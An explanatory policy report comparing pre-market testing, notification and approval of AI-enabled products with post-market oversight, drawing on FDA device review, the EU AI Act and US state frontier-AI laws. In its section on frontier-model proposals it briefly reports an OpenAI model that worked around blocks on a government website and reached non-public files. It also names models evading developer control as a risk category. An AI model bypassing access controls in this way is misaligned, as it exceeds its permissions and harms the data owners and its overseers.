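# Pre-Market Testing and Notification of AI-Enabled Products, and How They Differ from Post-Market Oversight

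## The two phases of product regulation and who acts in each

Product regulation consists of rules that a maker must meet to sell a product and that an authority can enforce once people are using it. It has two phases, before and after release. In the pre-market phase, the maker tests the product against set requirements, records the results and, under some laws, sends them to a public body or waits for permission. In the post-market phase, the maker collects data on how the product performs, and an authority can investigate it, order changes or take it off the market. Most laws use both phases but rely more on one. AI-enabled products, meaning products or services whose behaviour depends on an AI model, also fall under such rules, but regulating them is more complicated because a maker can change them quickly by sending out an update.

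### Where the line falls

Lawyers call the moment of release "placing on the market". Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, this means first making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available in the Union. The definitions on the website of the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, include free supply in the course of a commercial activity, so a company's free chatbot counts.

The European Commission treats placing on the market as the decisive moment for all EU product law in its Blue Guide, a handbook published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022). By then the maker must have finished the design, the risk assessment and the conformity assessment (the procedure that establishes that a product meets the law), signed a declaration, affixed the CE mark and compiled a technical file. Handing over pre-production units for testing, showing a prototype at a trade fair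 under controlled conditions, or keeping finished stock in a warehouse does not count as placing on the market. Each unit is placed on the market separately, so a new rule applies to the next toaster produced even if the model has been on sale for years.

Software may have to go through the pre-market phase more than once. Under the Blue Guide, an update counts as maintenance as long as it cannot affect compliance. It turns the product into a new one, so all the pre-market duties apply again, when three conditions all hold: the update changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in the initial risk assessment; it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the risk; and someone makes the updated product available. The first condition gives manufacturers a reason to anticipate many possible changes in the initial assessment.

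### Duties before release

Six duties recur in these laws. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Duty | Who tests | Who decides that sales may begin | Must the maker wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Maker | Maker | No |
| Self-declaration | Maker | Maker, which signs a statement that the product meets the law | No |
| Registration | Maker | Maker; the authority only records the product | Only to complete the entry |
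| Notification | Maker | Maker, unless the law lets the authority object | Depends on the law |
| Outside certification | Maker, with checks by an outside body | The outside body | Yes |
| Approval | Usually the maker; the authority reviews the results | Authority | Yes |

Even under the strictest pre-market controls, the authority mostly reviews the results of tests that the maker ran. Under self-declaration, it may never see those results, because the maker keeps the technical file and hands it over if an authority asks. In the EU, third-party certification is carried out by notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state has designated for the purpose and are often private firms.

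Notification means sending an authority information about a product. The term can mislead because a law may let the maker start selling the same day or make it wait for an answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, runs a procedure called premarket notification, or 510(k). It is a form of approval, because the maker has to wait until the agency clears the product. At least 255 AI devices for radiology passed through it in 2025, according to *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* by the trade journalist Liz Carey.

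### Tools after release

| Tool | Who gathers the facts | Who decides | Does the product stay on sale meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Maker | Maker | Yes |
| Incident reports | Maker, often from users' accounts | Authority, on whether to follow up | Yes |
| Inspection | Authority | Authority | Yes |
| Orders | Authority | Authority | Until the order takes effect |
| Fines | Authority | Authority or court | Yes, unless an order comes too |
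| Recall | Maker or authority | Maker by choice, or authority by order | Often not |
| Liability | The injured person | Court | Yes |

Monitoring is the maker's job, and people often confuse it with post-market oversight, which is the authority's supervision of products in use. Incident reports connect the two. CMS's *Governance and post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance* (2024), a law firm's summary of the AI Act, gives the European reporting deadlines for high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. The provider has to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

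The authority's own powers go further. It can demand the provider's training and testing data and, under certain conditions, the source code. It can then order a correction, a withdrawal (which stops further supply) or a recall (which covers products already in use). For software, a recall is often an update. Most of this has yet to take effect. The rules for high-risk systems start to apply on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

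Liability works without any regulatory authority. The AI Now Institute, a research group, uses it as the standard example of regulation after the event because a company pays for harm its product has caused the public.

### Two kinds of independence

An authority is independent in the ordinary sense if it takes no direction from the firms it supervises. It is independent in a stronger sense if it also takes no direction from the government in office, so a minister cannot tell it which products to approve or take action against.

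On 15 January 2021, days before a change of president, the outgoing political leadership of the US health department published a request for comments on the FDA's behalf. It asked whether to permanently exempt a range of devices from premarket notification, including AI software that reads or sorts chest X-rays (American College of Radiology, 2021). The new administration withdrew the plan three months later, according to the American College of Radiology's *HHS Rejects Former Secretary 510(k) Exemption Proposals* (2021). The department's position on whether such software needed review before sale therefore changed with an election. In October 2025, a petition on behalf of the company Harrison.ai sought a partial exemption for much the same software. The FDA refused it in April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The refusal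 is some evidence that the agency is independent of industry, but it doesn't show how well the agency could resist pressure from its own department.

### An example: software that flags urgent chest X-rays

The software in those disputes is a good test case for both phases. It examines each new chest X-ray for signs of an emergency and flags the suspicious ones so that a radiologist can read them first. It doesn't make a diagnosis or remove any image from the queue. Its errors can still hurt people in two ways. The software may fail to flag an urgent case, or a flag may push other patients further back. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists both risks.

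Before release, the South Korean company VUNO tested its software on existing scans from the United States, having trained it on scans from South Korea and India. Three radiologists supplied the correct answers. The published percentages imply that the software found 231 of 242 collapsed lungs and wrongly flagged 17 of the 474 scans that showed none. It also found 389 of 403 cases of fluid around the lung and wrongly flagged 39 of 797 scans. VUNO sent the FDA these results in a submission dated 21 May 2024. On 15 November, the FDA (2024) replied that the product was substantially equivalent to one already on sale and that VUNO could market it.

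The same letter lists duties that continue after sale. VUNO has to report harmful events, maintain a quality system and document every design change, and some changes need a new submission. Suppose a hospital then buys a new type of scanner and the software begins to miss collapsed lungs on its images. Any response depends on someone noticing. A radiologist may notice and complain to VUNO, which investigates, reports to the FDA and sends out a corrected version. If VUNO does too little, the agency can inspect the company and press for a recall, and a harmed patient can sue.

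### Who holds the evidence and who must prove what

Before release, the maker holds nearly all the evidence: the training data, the test results, the code and the knowledge of what went wrong during development. Under an approval regime, it also bears the burden of showing that the product meets the standard, and a gap in its evidence keeps the product off the market. The FDA gave an example in April 2026, when it refused the Harrison.ai petition. Carey reported that the agency had looked at several years of cleared submissions for one type of software that helps radiologists detect or diagnose disease. It had put every one of them on hold at some point, each time partly because of faults in the performance tests or their results. In many cases, the maker already had an earlier product of this kind on the market.

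Self-declaration leaves the maker with the same duty to have proof, but nobody has to be convinced before sales begin.

After release, the evidence is spread among several parties. The maker still has the code and the complaints, the hospital has the images and the final diagnoses, and the authority has whatever people have sent it. The burden also shifts to the authority, which needs grounds to interfere with a product that is now lawfully on sale. This can decide whether it acts at all. Under the AI Act, as CMS summarises it, the authority has to find that a system breaks the rules, or that it complies but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. Missing paperwork is much easier to establish. The authority can restrict or prohibit a high-risk system because its declaration of conformity, technical documents or entry in the EU database is absent, without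 showing that anyone is at risk.

### Rules for one stage, checks at another

A duty can apply before release without anyone checking compliance before release. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) builds its framework on this point, separating the stage a rule targets ("rule timing") from the stage at which someone assesses compliance ("scrutiny timing"). It defines three stages: *ex-ante*, before a firm trains its model; *ex-interim*, between training and deployment; and *ex-post*, after deployment.

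A ban on using race in a model that decides on loans is an ex-ante rule. A regulator can check compliance when licensing the developer, when assessing the finished model, or only after lending figures show a disparity. A requirement to stress-test the trained model is an ex-interim rule, which can be checked at either of the last two stages. A limit on actual disparities in lending is an ex-post rule, which can be checked only at the last stage. Six of the nine combinations of rule type and check timing are possible, since nobody can assess compliance with a rule before the stage it governs. Self-declaration combines pre-market rules with post-market scrutiny, while approval puts the scrutiny before release as well.

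Gillis and colleagues see most promise in the middle stage. A loan officer who relies on judgement has no policy that a regulator could examine in advance, but a trained model is fixed, so a regulator can test it before anyone uses it to make decisions. Results in use also depend partly on luck, so a regulator who punishes bad results will sometimes punish a firm that behaved well.

They illustrate this with a lender that chooses between a risky and a conservative lending model. The training data look promising with probability 3/4, and in that case the economy turns out good with probability 2/3 and bad with probability 1/3. Otherwise, the economy is certain to be bad. The regulator values the risky model at 5 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, and the conservative model at 2 in either. It therefore prefers the risky model when the data look promising, because that model's expected value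 is then 2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 1 = 3, compared with 2 for the conservative model. When the data do not look promising, it prefers the conservative model. The lender always prefers the risky one. Inspecting a model costs the regulator *c*.

| Regime | Expected value to the regulator | Expected profit of the lender |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky model before training | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty for any bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
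| Inspection of the model before deployment | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

The regulator gets 2.75 when the lender picks the right model each time (3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 2). The last regime achieves this with fewer inspections. The lender behaves well from the start because it expects an inspection if things go badly, and the regulator has to inspect only when a risky model coincides with a bad economy, which happens a quarter of the time.

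The advantage over plain penalties is less secure than the table suggests. The heavy penalty fails because it deters the lender from using the risky model even when both it and the regulator want that model used. A milder penalty that only wiped out the lender's profit would lead it to choose correctly, and by the same arithmetic the regulator would get its 2.75 without inspecting anything. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that the milder penalty works here, but reply that it could fail if a good economy sometimes followed bad data, because a lender with limited liability might then gamble.

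Inspection after a bad outcome depends on the regulator learning that the outcome was bad. This weakness is not apparent in the lending example because loan defaults appear in a lender's accounts. But the FDA argued in its 2026 refusal that, with radiology software, the patient's true condition may not be known before an error has led to a misdiagnosis.

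## The case for requiring approval before release

Supporters of approval want the maker of an AI-enabled product to prove its case to an authority, which would then decide whether the product may go on sale. They argue that an authority that waits for bad outcomes may learn of them only after people have suffered. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2024) propose a licence for high-risk AI, under which a system would be unlawful until its provider showed that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

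Two research institutes have looked to the FDA as an example for AI regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends approval for foundation models, which are general-purpose models such as GPT-4 that other companies build into their own products. The AI Now Institute, in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), considers approval potentially the most powerful stage at which a regulator can act, but takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

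### Why supporters want the check to come first

Malgieri and Pasquale write that some wrongs arising from AI are "too serious to be recompensed ex post". Litigation can take years, and the same system may affect many more people before a court sets a precedent. A company that expects a small fine can also treat it as a cost of doing business.

A late intervention can also cause harm. Italy's data protection authority banned Replika, a companion chatbot, and ChatGPT in 2023, after people had come to rely on them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the bans were warranted but say that many users suffered emotional distress, so the authority risked hurting people whether it acted or not. This is a good reason to act early, but not necessarily to require approval, because an authority that stepped in within days of release would have faced much less of this problem.

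A developer knows far more about its product than the authority does, and requiring approval gives it a reason to share what it knows. In *An FDA for AI?*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote the Ada Lovelace Institute's paper. Dunlop said that under approval the developer would have to find the risks, whereas in Britain at the time the government's AI Safety Institute had secured early access to models but had to find the risks itself.

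Approval also gives the authority more leverage than a fine does. Suppose a company expects a product to earn $500 million a year and sees a one-in-five chance of a $100 million fine if it skips a safety test. The expected fine is $20 million, about two weeks of earnings, so the company would lose less by skipping the test than by delaying the release a month to run it. If the company can't sell the product without the test, skipping it costs $500 million a year. At the same odds, a fine would have to reach $2.5 billion to match one year of lost sales.

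Over time, this pressure can produce new knowledge. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute hopes for something similar with AI, whose developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. It also wants developers to prove that their products work, because no one can weigh a product's risks against benefits that haven't been measured.

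Supporters disagree about what should need approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require it for foundation models, because a fault in one can spread to every product built on it, and would require a second approval for applications in critical or high-risk areas. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods carry over best to finished applications. An evaluator can check whether X-ray software finds collapsed lungs, but nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with a model that people use for thousands of purposes.

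Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices, for example by requiring proof once a system is used by or affects more than a million people. That would make licensing easier to administer, but it would also let a product reach a million people before anyone checked it, which weakens the argument about irreparable harm.

### How the FDA admits AI devices

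The FDA must first decide whether a piece of software is a medical device. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, healthy-lifestyle apps and electronic patient records. It has also excluded some tools that advise doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The agency sorts what remains into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). There are three main routes through review.

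| Route | Which devices | What the maker has to show | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | Clinical studies, laboratory tests and details of manufacturing |
| De Novo | Novel devices of low or moderate risk | That the rules for all devices, plus any special rules for the new type, give the same assurance | Performance tests, often with clinical data, and a plan for controlling each risk |
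| 510(k) | Mostly Class II, with a comparable device lawfully on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | A comparison of the two, performance tests and sometimes clinical data |

Premarket approval is the closest of these routes to new drug approval, because the FDA judges the device on its own evidence rather than by comparing it with another device. Few AI devices have taken it.

The De Novo route exists because a device with nothing comparable on the market falls into Class III by default, however modest its risk. In February 2018, the FDA used it to authorize software from Viz.ai that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and alerts a specialist. Viz.ai had submitted a study of 300 scans that compared the software with two neuroradiologists, along with evidence that its alerts could reach a specialist sooner. The decision created a new type of device with its own special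 rules. Software that flags urgent chest X-rays belongs to the same type, so VUNO could use the 510(k) route six years later.

A 510(k) review turns on a comparison, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The maker names a device that is lawfully on the market, known as the predicate.
2. The FDA checks that the new device has the same intended use. If it doesn't, the two are not equivalent.
3. The FDA compares the technology. If the differences raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, the two are not equivalent.
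4. If the differences raise no such questions, the maker's data have to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A device that fails has to go through De Novo or premarket approval, unless the maker can submit a better 510(k).

Despite the name "premarket notification", the maker has to wait for the FDA's finding before it can sell the device. VUNO waited 178 days.

Substantial equivalence is a weaker test than the word "approval" suggests. The FDA asks whether a device is as good as its predicate, which may have reached the market by comparison with an even older device. Makers of software that reads scans can often test it on stored images, as VUNO did. Testing on stored images measures accuracy, but it can't establish whether patients get treatment sooner or recover more often.

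By June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agency did not appear to have authorised any that used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Its record is therefore much stronger evidence about reviewing software with a narrow task than about reviewing general-purpose models. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, so later changes often need a new submission unless the maker has an authorised change control plan.

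### Proposals for frontier models

Several current proposals would extend checks before release to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Most stop short of approval.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a limit on how fast AI can build its own successors, and measures to pace the development of frontier models. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would let the government block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These powers would apply earlier than an approval for sale, because they would cover models that a company uses only internally.

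Anthropic had already circulated a more detailed draft bill in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a company and its frontier models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

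That threshold reverses the burden of proof that Malgieri and Pasquale want. If the evaluators couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous, the company could release it. Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal, the company would first have to show that the model was safe.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the government power to block unsafe models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. But the bill doesn't require a model to achieve any particular result, so a developer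 could still deploy one that tested poorly.

Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and could pass a bill, though the White House may resist.

Australia's government announced plans to regulate frontier AI companies on 10 November 2026, following a June incident in which an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines worked around blocks on a government website and reached non-public files. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that OpenAI informed the government only months later. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists the proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain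 security controls, manage serious risks, permit independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. None of the six duties would require companies to get the regulator's approval before release, and the government has not said when it will introduce the legislation.

Even a strict national approval law can't stop a company abroad from building a model, though it can keep that model off the domestic market. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks an international agreement would probably be needed too.

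### Objections and replies

While a product is under review, people who would benefit from it go without it. The FDA aims to decide a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers, and VUNO's case took about twice that in total. Such delays may matter more for AI because it changes quickly. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at the large AI companies in only four years. A six-month review would take up an eighth of that period.

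The Ada Lovelace Institute's answer is to involve the regulator early, so that a developer can agree on a test protocol during development and finish much of the work before applying for approval. This is convincing where the regulator already knows which tests to require, as with X-ray software. With a frontier model, the two sides might still be working out the tests when the model is ready for release.

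Another worry is that large companies will use approval requirements to their advantage, since they can afford lawyers and long trials. The AI Now Institute notes that Microsoft lobbied for a licensing scheme and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a licensing agency to US senators. It also sees the FDA as a clear example of how regulatory hurdles can hinder competition, and it calls the movement of staff between the agency and industry an endemic problem.

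In the interview with Hendrix, Dunlop replied that the market for foundation models may tend towards a few large firms anyway, because a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If so, strict scrutiny of those firms shuts out few newcomers. Dunlop also pointed to the European Medicines Agency, which has an office that helps smaller companies with the rules and may reduce their fees. The argument about training costs doesn't apply to the maker of a narrower product, who might be able to build it with a small model and a good collection of scans but not get through years of clinical trials.

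Reviews before release also need funding. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest charging the companies, as does the Ada Lovelace Institute. The FDA already charges companies for its reviews, and the AI Now Institute accepts that the fees give the agency adequate resources. But the FDA has to submit its budgets regularly to the companies that pay, which gives them leverage over it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the fees to be mandatory, so that no company can withhold money from a regulator it dislikes. Companies could still bargain over the amount, so a law that set the amount and gave them no say in how the agency spends it would protect the reviewers better. Anthropic's draft bill addresses the same conflict of interest among outside evaluators. It would let companies pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, although an evaluator might still go easy on a client to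 be hired again.

Expertise may be harder to secure than money, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that a regulator short of expertise may come to depend on the industry. It recommends a budget comparable to those of regulators in other safety-critical fields. In Britain, for example, the Civil Aviation Authority had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation had about £90 million and 700 staff. The institute also wants independent experts from universities and government to support the regulator.

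Dunlop also replies that regulators learn through approval, because each application brings them evidence they would not otherwise see. The FDA built up its knowledge this way. But Stein noted that the agency dates from 1906 and that nobody has a hundred years to do the same for AI. Dunlop's argument is plausible for the long run, but a new authority would have to judge its first models before it had learned much.

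### Safety problems in approved drugs

New drugs face stricter review before sale than almost any AI device, so their record after approval gives some idea of the best that pre-market review can do. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017, JAMA) followed 222 medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, counting safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and the agency's public messages about newly found risks. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the medicines, or 32%, had at least one such event. The first came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

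Of the 123 events, only three were withdrawals, while 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety messages. The FDA seems to have approved few drugs that later proved too dangerous to sell, but it often approved drugs before anyone knew of serious risks that doctors needed to hear about. The count includes only problems that the agency noticed and acted on, so it probably understates how much the trials missed. It also doesn't measure how many dangerous drugs the approval requirement kept off the market, which is the main benefit that supporters expect. AI-enabled products may do worse on this measure because, unlike drugs, they can change after approval.

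The study also bears on the objection about delay. Safety events were more common among drugs that the FDA had approved close to its decision deadline, and among those it had approved early based on provisional evidence of benefit. They were less common among drugs reviewed in under 200 days. These figures suggest that a longer review doesn't guarantee safety, and that reviewers facing a deadline may approve a drug before they have settled their doubts. They don't show that faster review is safer, because the quick decisions may have involved easier cases.

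## The case for testing and reporting without official approval

Another approach requires the maker to test its AI-enabled product, record the results and publish them or send them to a public body, but lets it release the product without waiting for official approval. Most of the rules now in force for frontier models work this way. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems are similar, because they usually let the maker certify its own product.

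Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues defend this approach most fully in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's frontier AI law. John Bailey reaches a similar view in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### Why supporters want evidence first

Singer and colleagues start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A reporting law eases the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the technical expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues trace this "trust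 but verify" approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared for Governor Gavin Newsom.

Bailey considers mandatory disclosure the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that names a particular test may be out of date within a year, but a duty to publish the results of whatever tests the company ran will last longer.

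An authority needs to know more to veto a model than to require testing and reporting. It has to decide which abilities are dangerous, which tests reveal them and what result is too high. The FDA can answer such questions for X-ray software, but nobody has comparable answers for a frontier model. Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024), whose paper shares the title *An FDA for AI?* with Hendrix's interview, conclude that a simple form of approval would suit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define when several companies modify the same model, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms. They don't rule out approval later, since better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could remove some of the obstacles.

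The value of an approval requirement depends on how accurate the tests are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies submit 100 models, of which five are dangerous, and the best available test flags 60% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. An authority that blocks every flagged model stops three dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and officially approves the other two dangerous models. Under a reporting law, all 100 models go on sale, but the authority can compare each model's test results with what happened afterwards and learn which tests predict trouble. An authority with a veto can't make that comparison for the 22 models it blocked.

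Even with such a poor test, the veto may be the better choice if a single dangerous model could kill thousands of people, because preventing those deaths would matter more than avoiding a delay to 19 safe models. An authority also needs enough results to learn whether a test works. Errors in reading X-rays are common, so it could soon tell whether a test predicted them, but a catastrophe might happen only once. The argument for gathering evidence first is therefore strongest for frequent, limited harms, yet the American state laws based on it cover the rarest and largest harms.

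Singer and colleagues also want California to go beyond reporting, by strengthening outside evaluation and responding to AI that could fully automate AI research. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome: one writer to Anthropic, another writer to the California office that receives companies' filings, and one adviser to OpenAI.

### Who has to file what

| Rule | What the maker provides | To whom | When | Must release wait? |
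|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: transparency report | Details of a new frontier model, with summaries of risk assessments from large developers | The public, on the maker's website | Before or at release | Only until the maker publishes it |
| The same three states: internal-use summary | Summary of risks from models the company uses itself | A state office | Every three months, or on another schedule | No |
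| New York and Illinois: disclosure statement | The company's name, addresses and owners | A state office | Before it develops or deploys a frontier model in the state | Until it files and pays its share of the costs |
| EU: notification | Notice that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will | No |
| EU Code of Practice: model report | Risk assessment, safeguards and reasons for release | The Commission's AI Office | By release, with a short extension in some cases | Not for an answer |
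| US Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model | Federal government | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Only if the company agrees |
| EU high-risk system, self-assessed | Declaration of conformity and, for most listed uses, a database entry | EU database; the maker keeps the technical file | Before release | Until the maker has completed them |
| EU high-risk system, outside assessment | Technical documentation and details of quality management | Usually a notified body | Before release | Yes, for a certificate |

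### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, whose corporate groups earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

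SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it decides that a model might be dangerous, what it does in that case, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, the same scale as in Anthropic's draft bill. The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control. A chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice would probably fall outside this definition. Unlike the draft bill, SB 53 doesn't let the government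 block a model that crosses the threshold, and uses the threshold only to determine what a company has to assess and report.

Each new or substantially modified frontier model also needs a transparency report. Every frontier developer must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much it involved outside evaluators. The law does not specify any tests or passing scores, and a company may report that it used no outside evaluators.

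The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the model's release, so a company can publish both at the same time, leaving outsiders no time to read the report first.

A company doesn't need a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. To cover this gap, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office may learn about a risky internal model several months after the developer's staff began using it.

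New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies much of this and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill text (New York State Senate, 2026) gives the state more control in a few places. The framework has to describe the company's practices "in detail", and a company needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries. The summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the office can also write further reporting rules, so it could respond to what it learns without a new law.

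Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* says that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence requirement, but the law lists only the company's names, addresses and owners as contents of the statement, and nothing about the safety of a model. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file, and the state's attorney general can seek larger penalties in court.

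Illinois requires similar disclosures from January 2027 and annual independent audits starting a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law, signed on 7 July 2026, as the first in the United States to require independent audits of large AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law, and the company must publish the audit report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

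The auditor has to say whether the company substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to test a model or decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Because the audit is annual, a model may have been on sale for months before the auditor looks at its paperwork. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, since financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

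### Notification and model reports in the EU

The EU learns about frontier models earlier. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American states. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it, so notice can arrive during training. The notice doesn't start a waiting period, but the provider can use it to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold.

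Providers also have to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission (2026) reports that most of the relevant companies have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance. Under the code, a company writes a model report before release. In it, the company describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and names conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, should receive the report by the time of release. If the office believes a company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and allow up to 15 more business days for the rest.

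The European code requires signatories to give the AI Office their reasons for going ahead, whereas California's SB 53 lets a company summarise its results and leave readers to judge them. Those summaries are public, though, so outside researchers can look for gaps in them, while the full European reports go to the AI Office.

The duties on these models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In that year, companies gave the AI Office information, and it questioned them about their methods in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It still prefers these dialogues now that it has enforcement powers. This is close to what Singer and colleagues recommend, except that the EU had already written the later powers into law.

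### Early access under Executive Order 14409

The US government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives its text. The order's provisions on frontier models work in four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold.
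2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

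The last step is a partial answer to the complaint that early access without a veto achieves nothing. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, a bank that gets it first can repair its systems before criminals have the same tool. The government reduces the harm without delaying the public release beyond what the company agreed to. But this works only for risks that someone can defend against in a few weeks, and the order's tests measure only cyber capabilities. A model that could help make a biological weapon but had weak hacking skills wouldn't meet the threshold.

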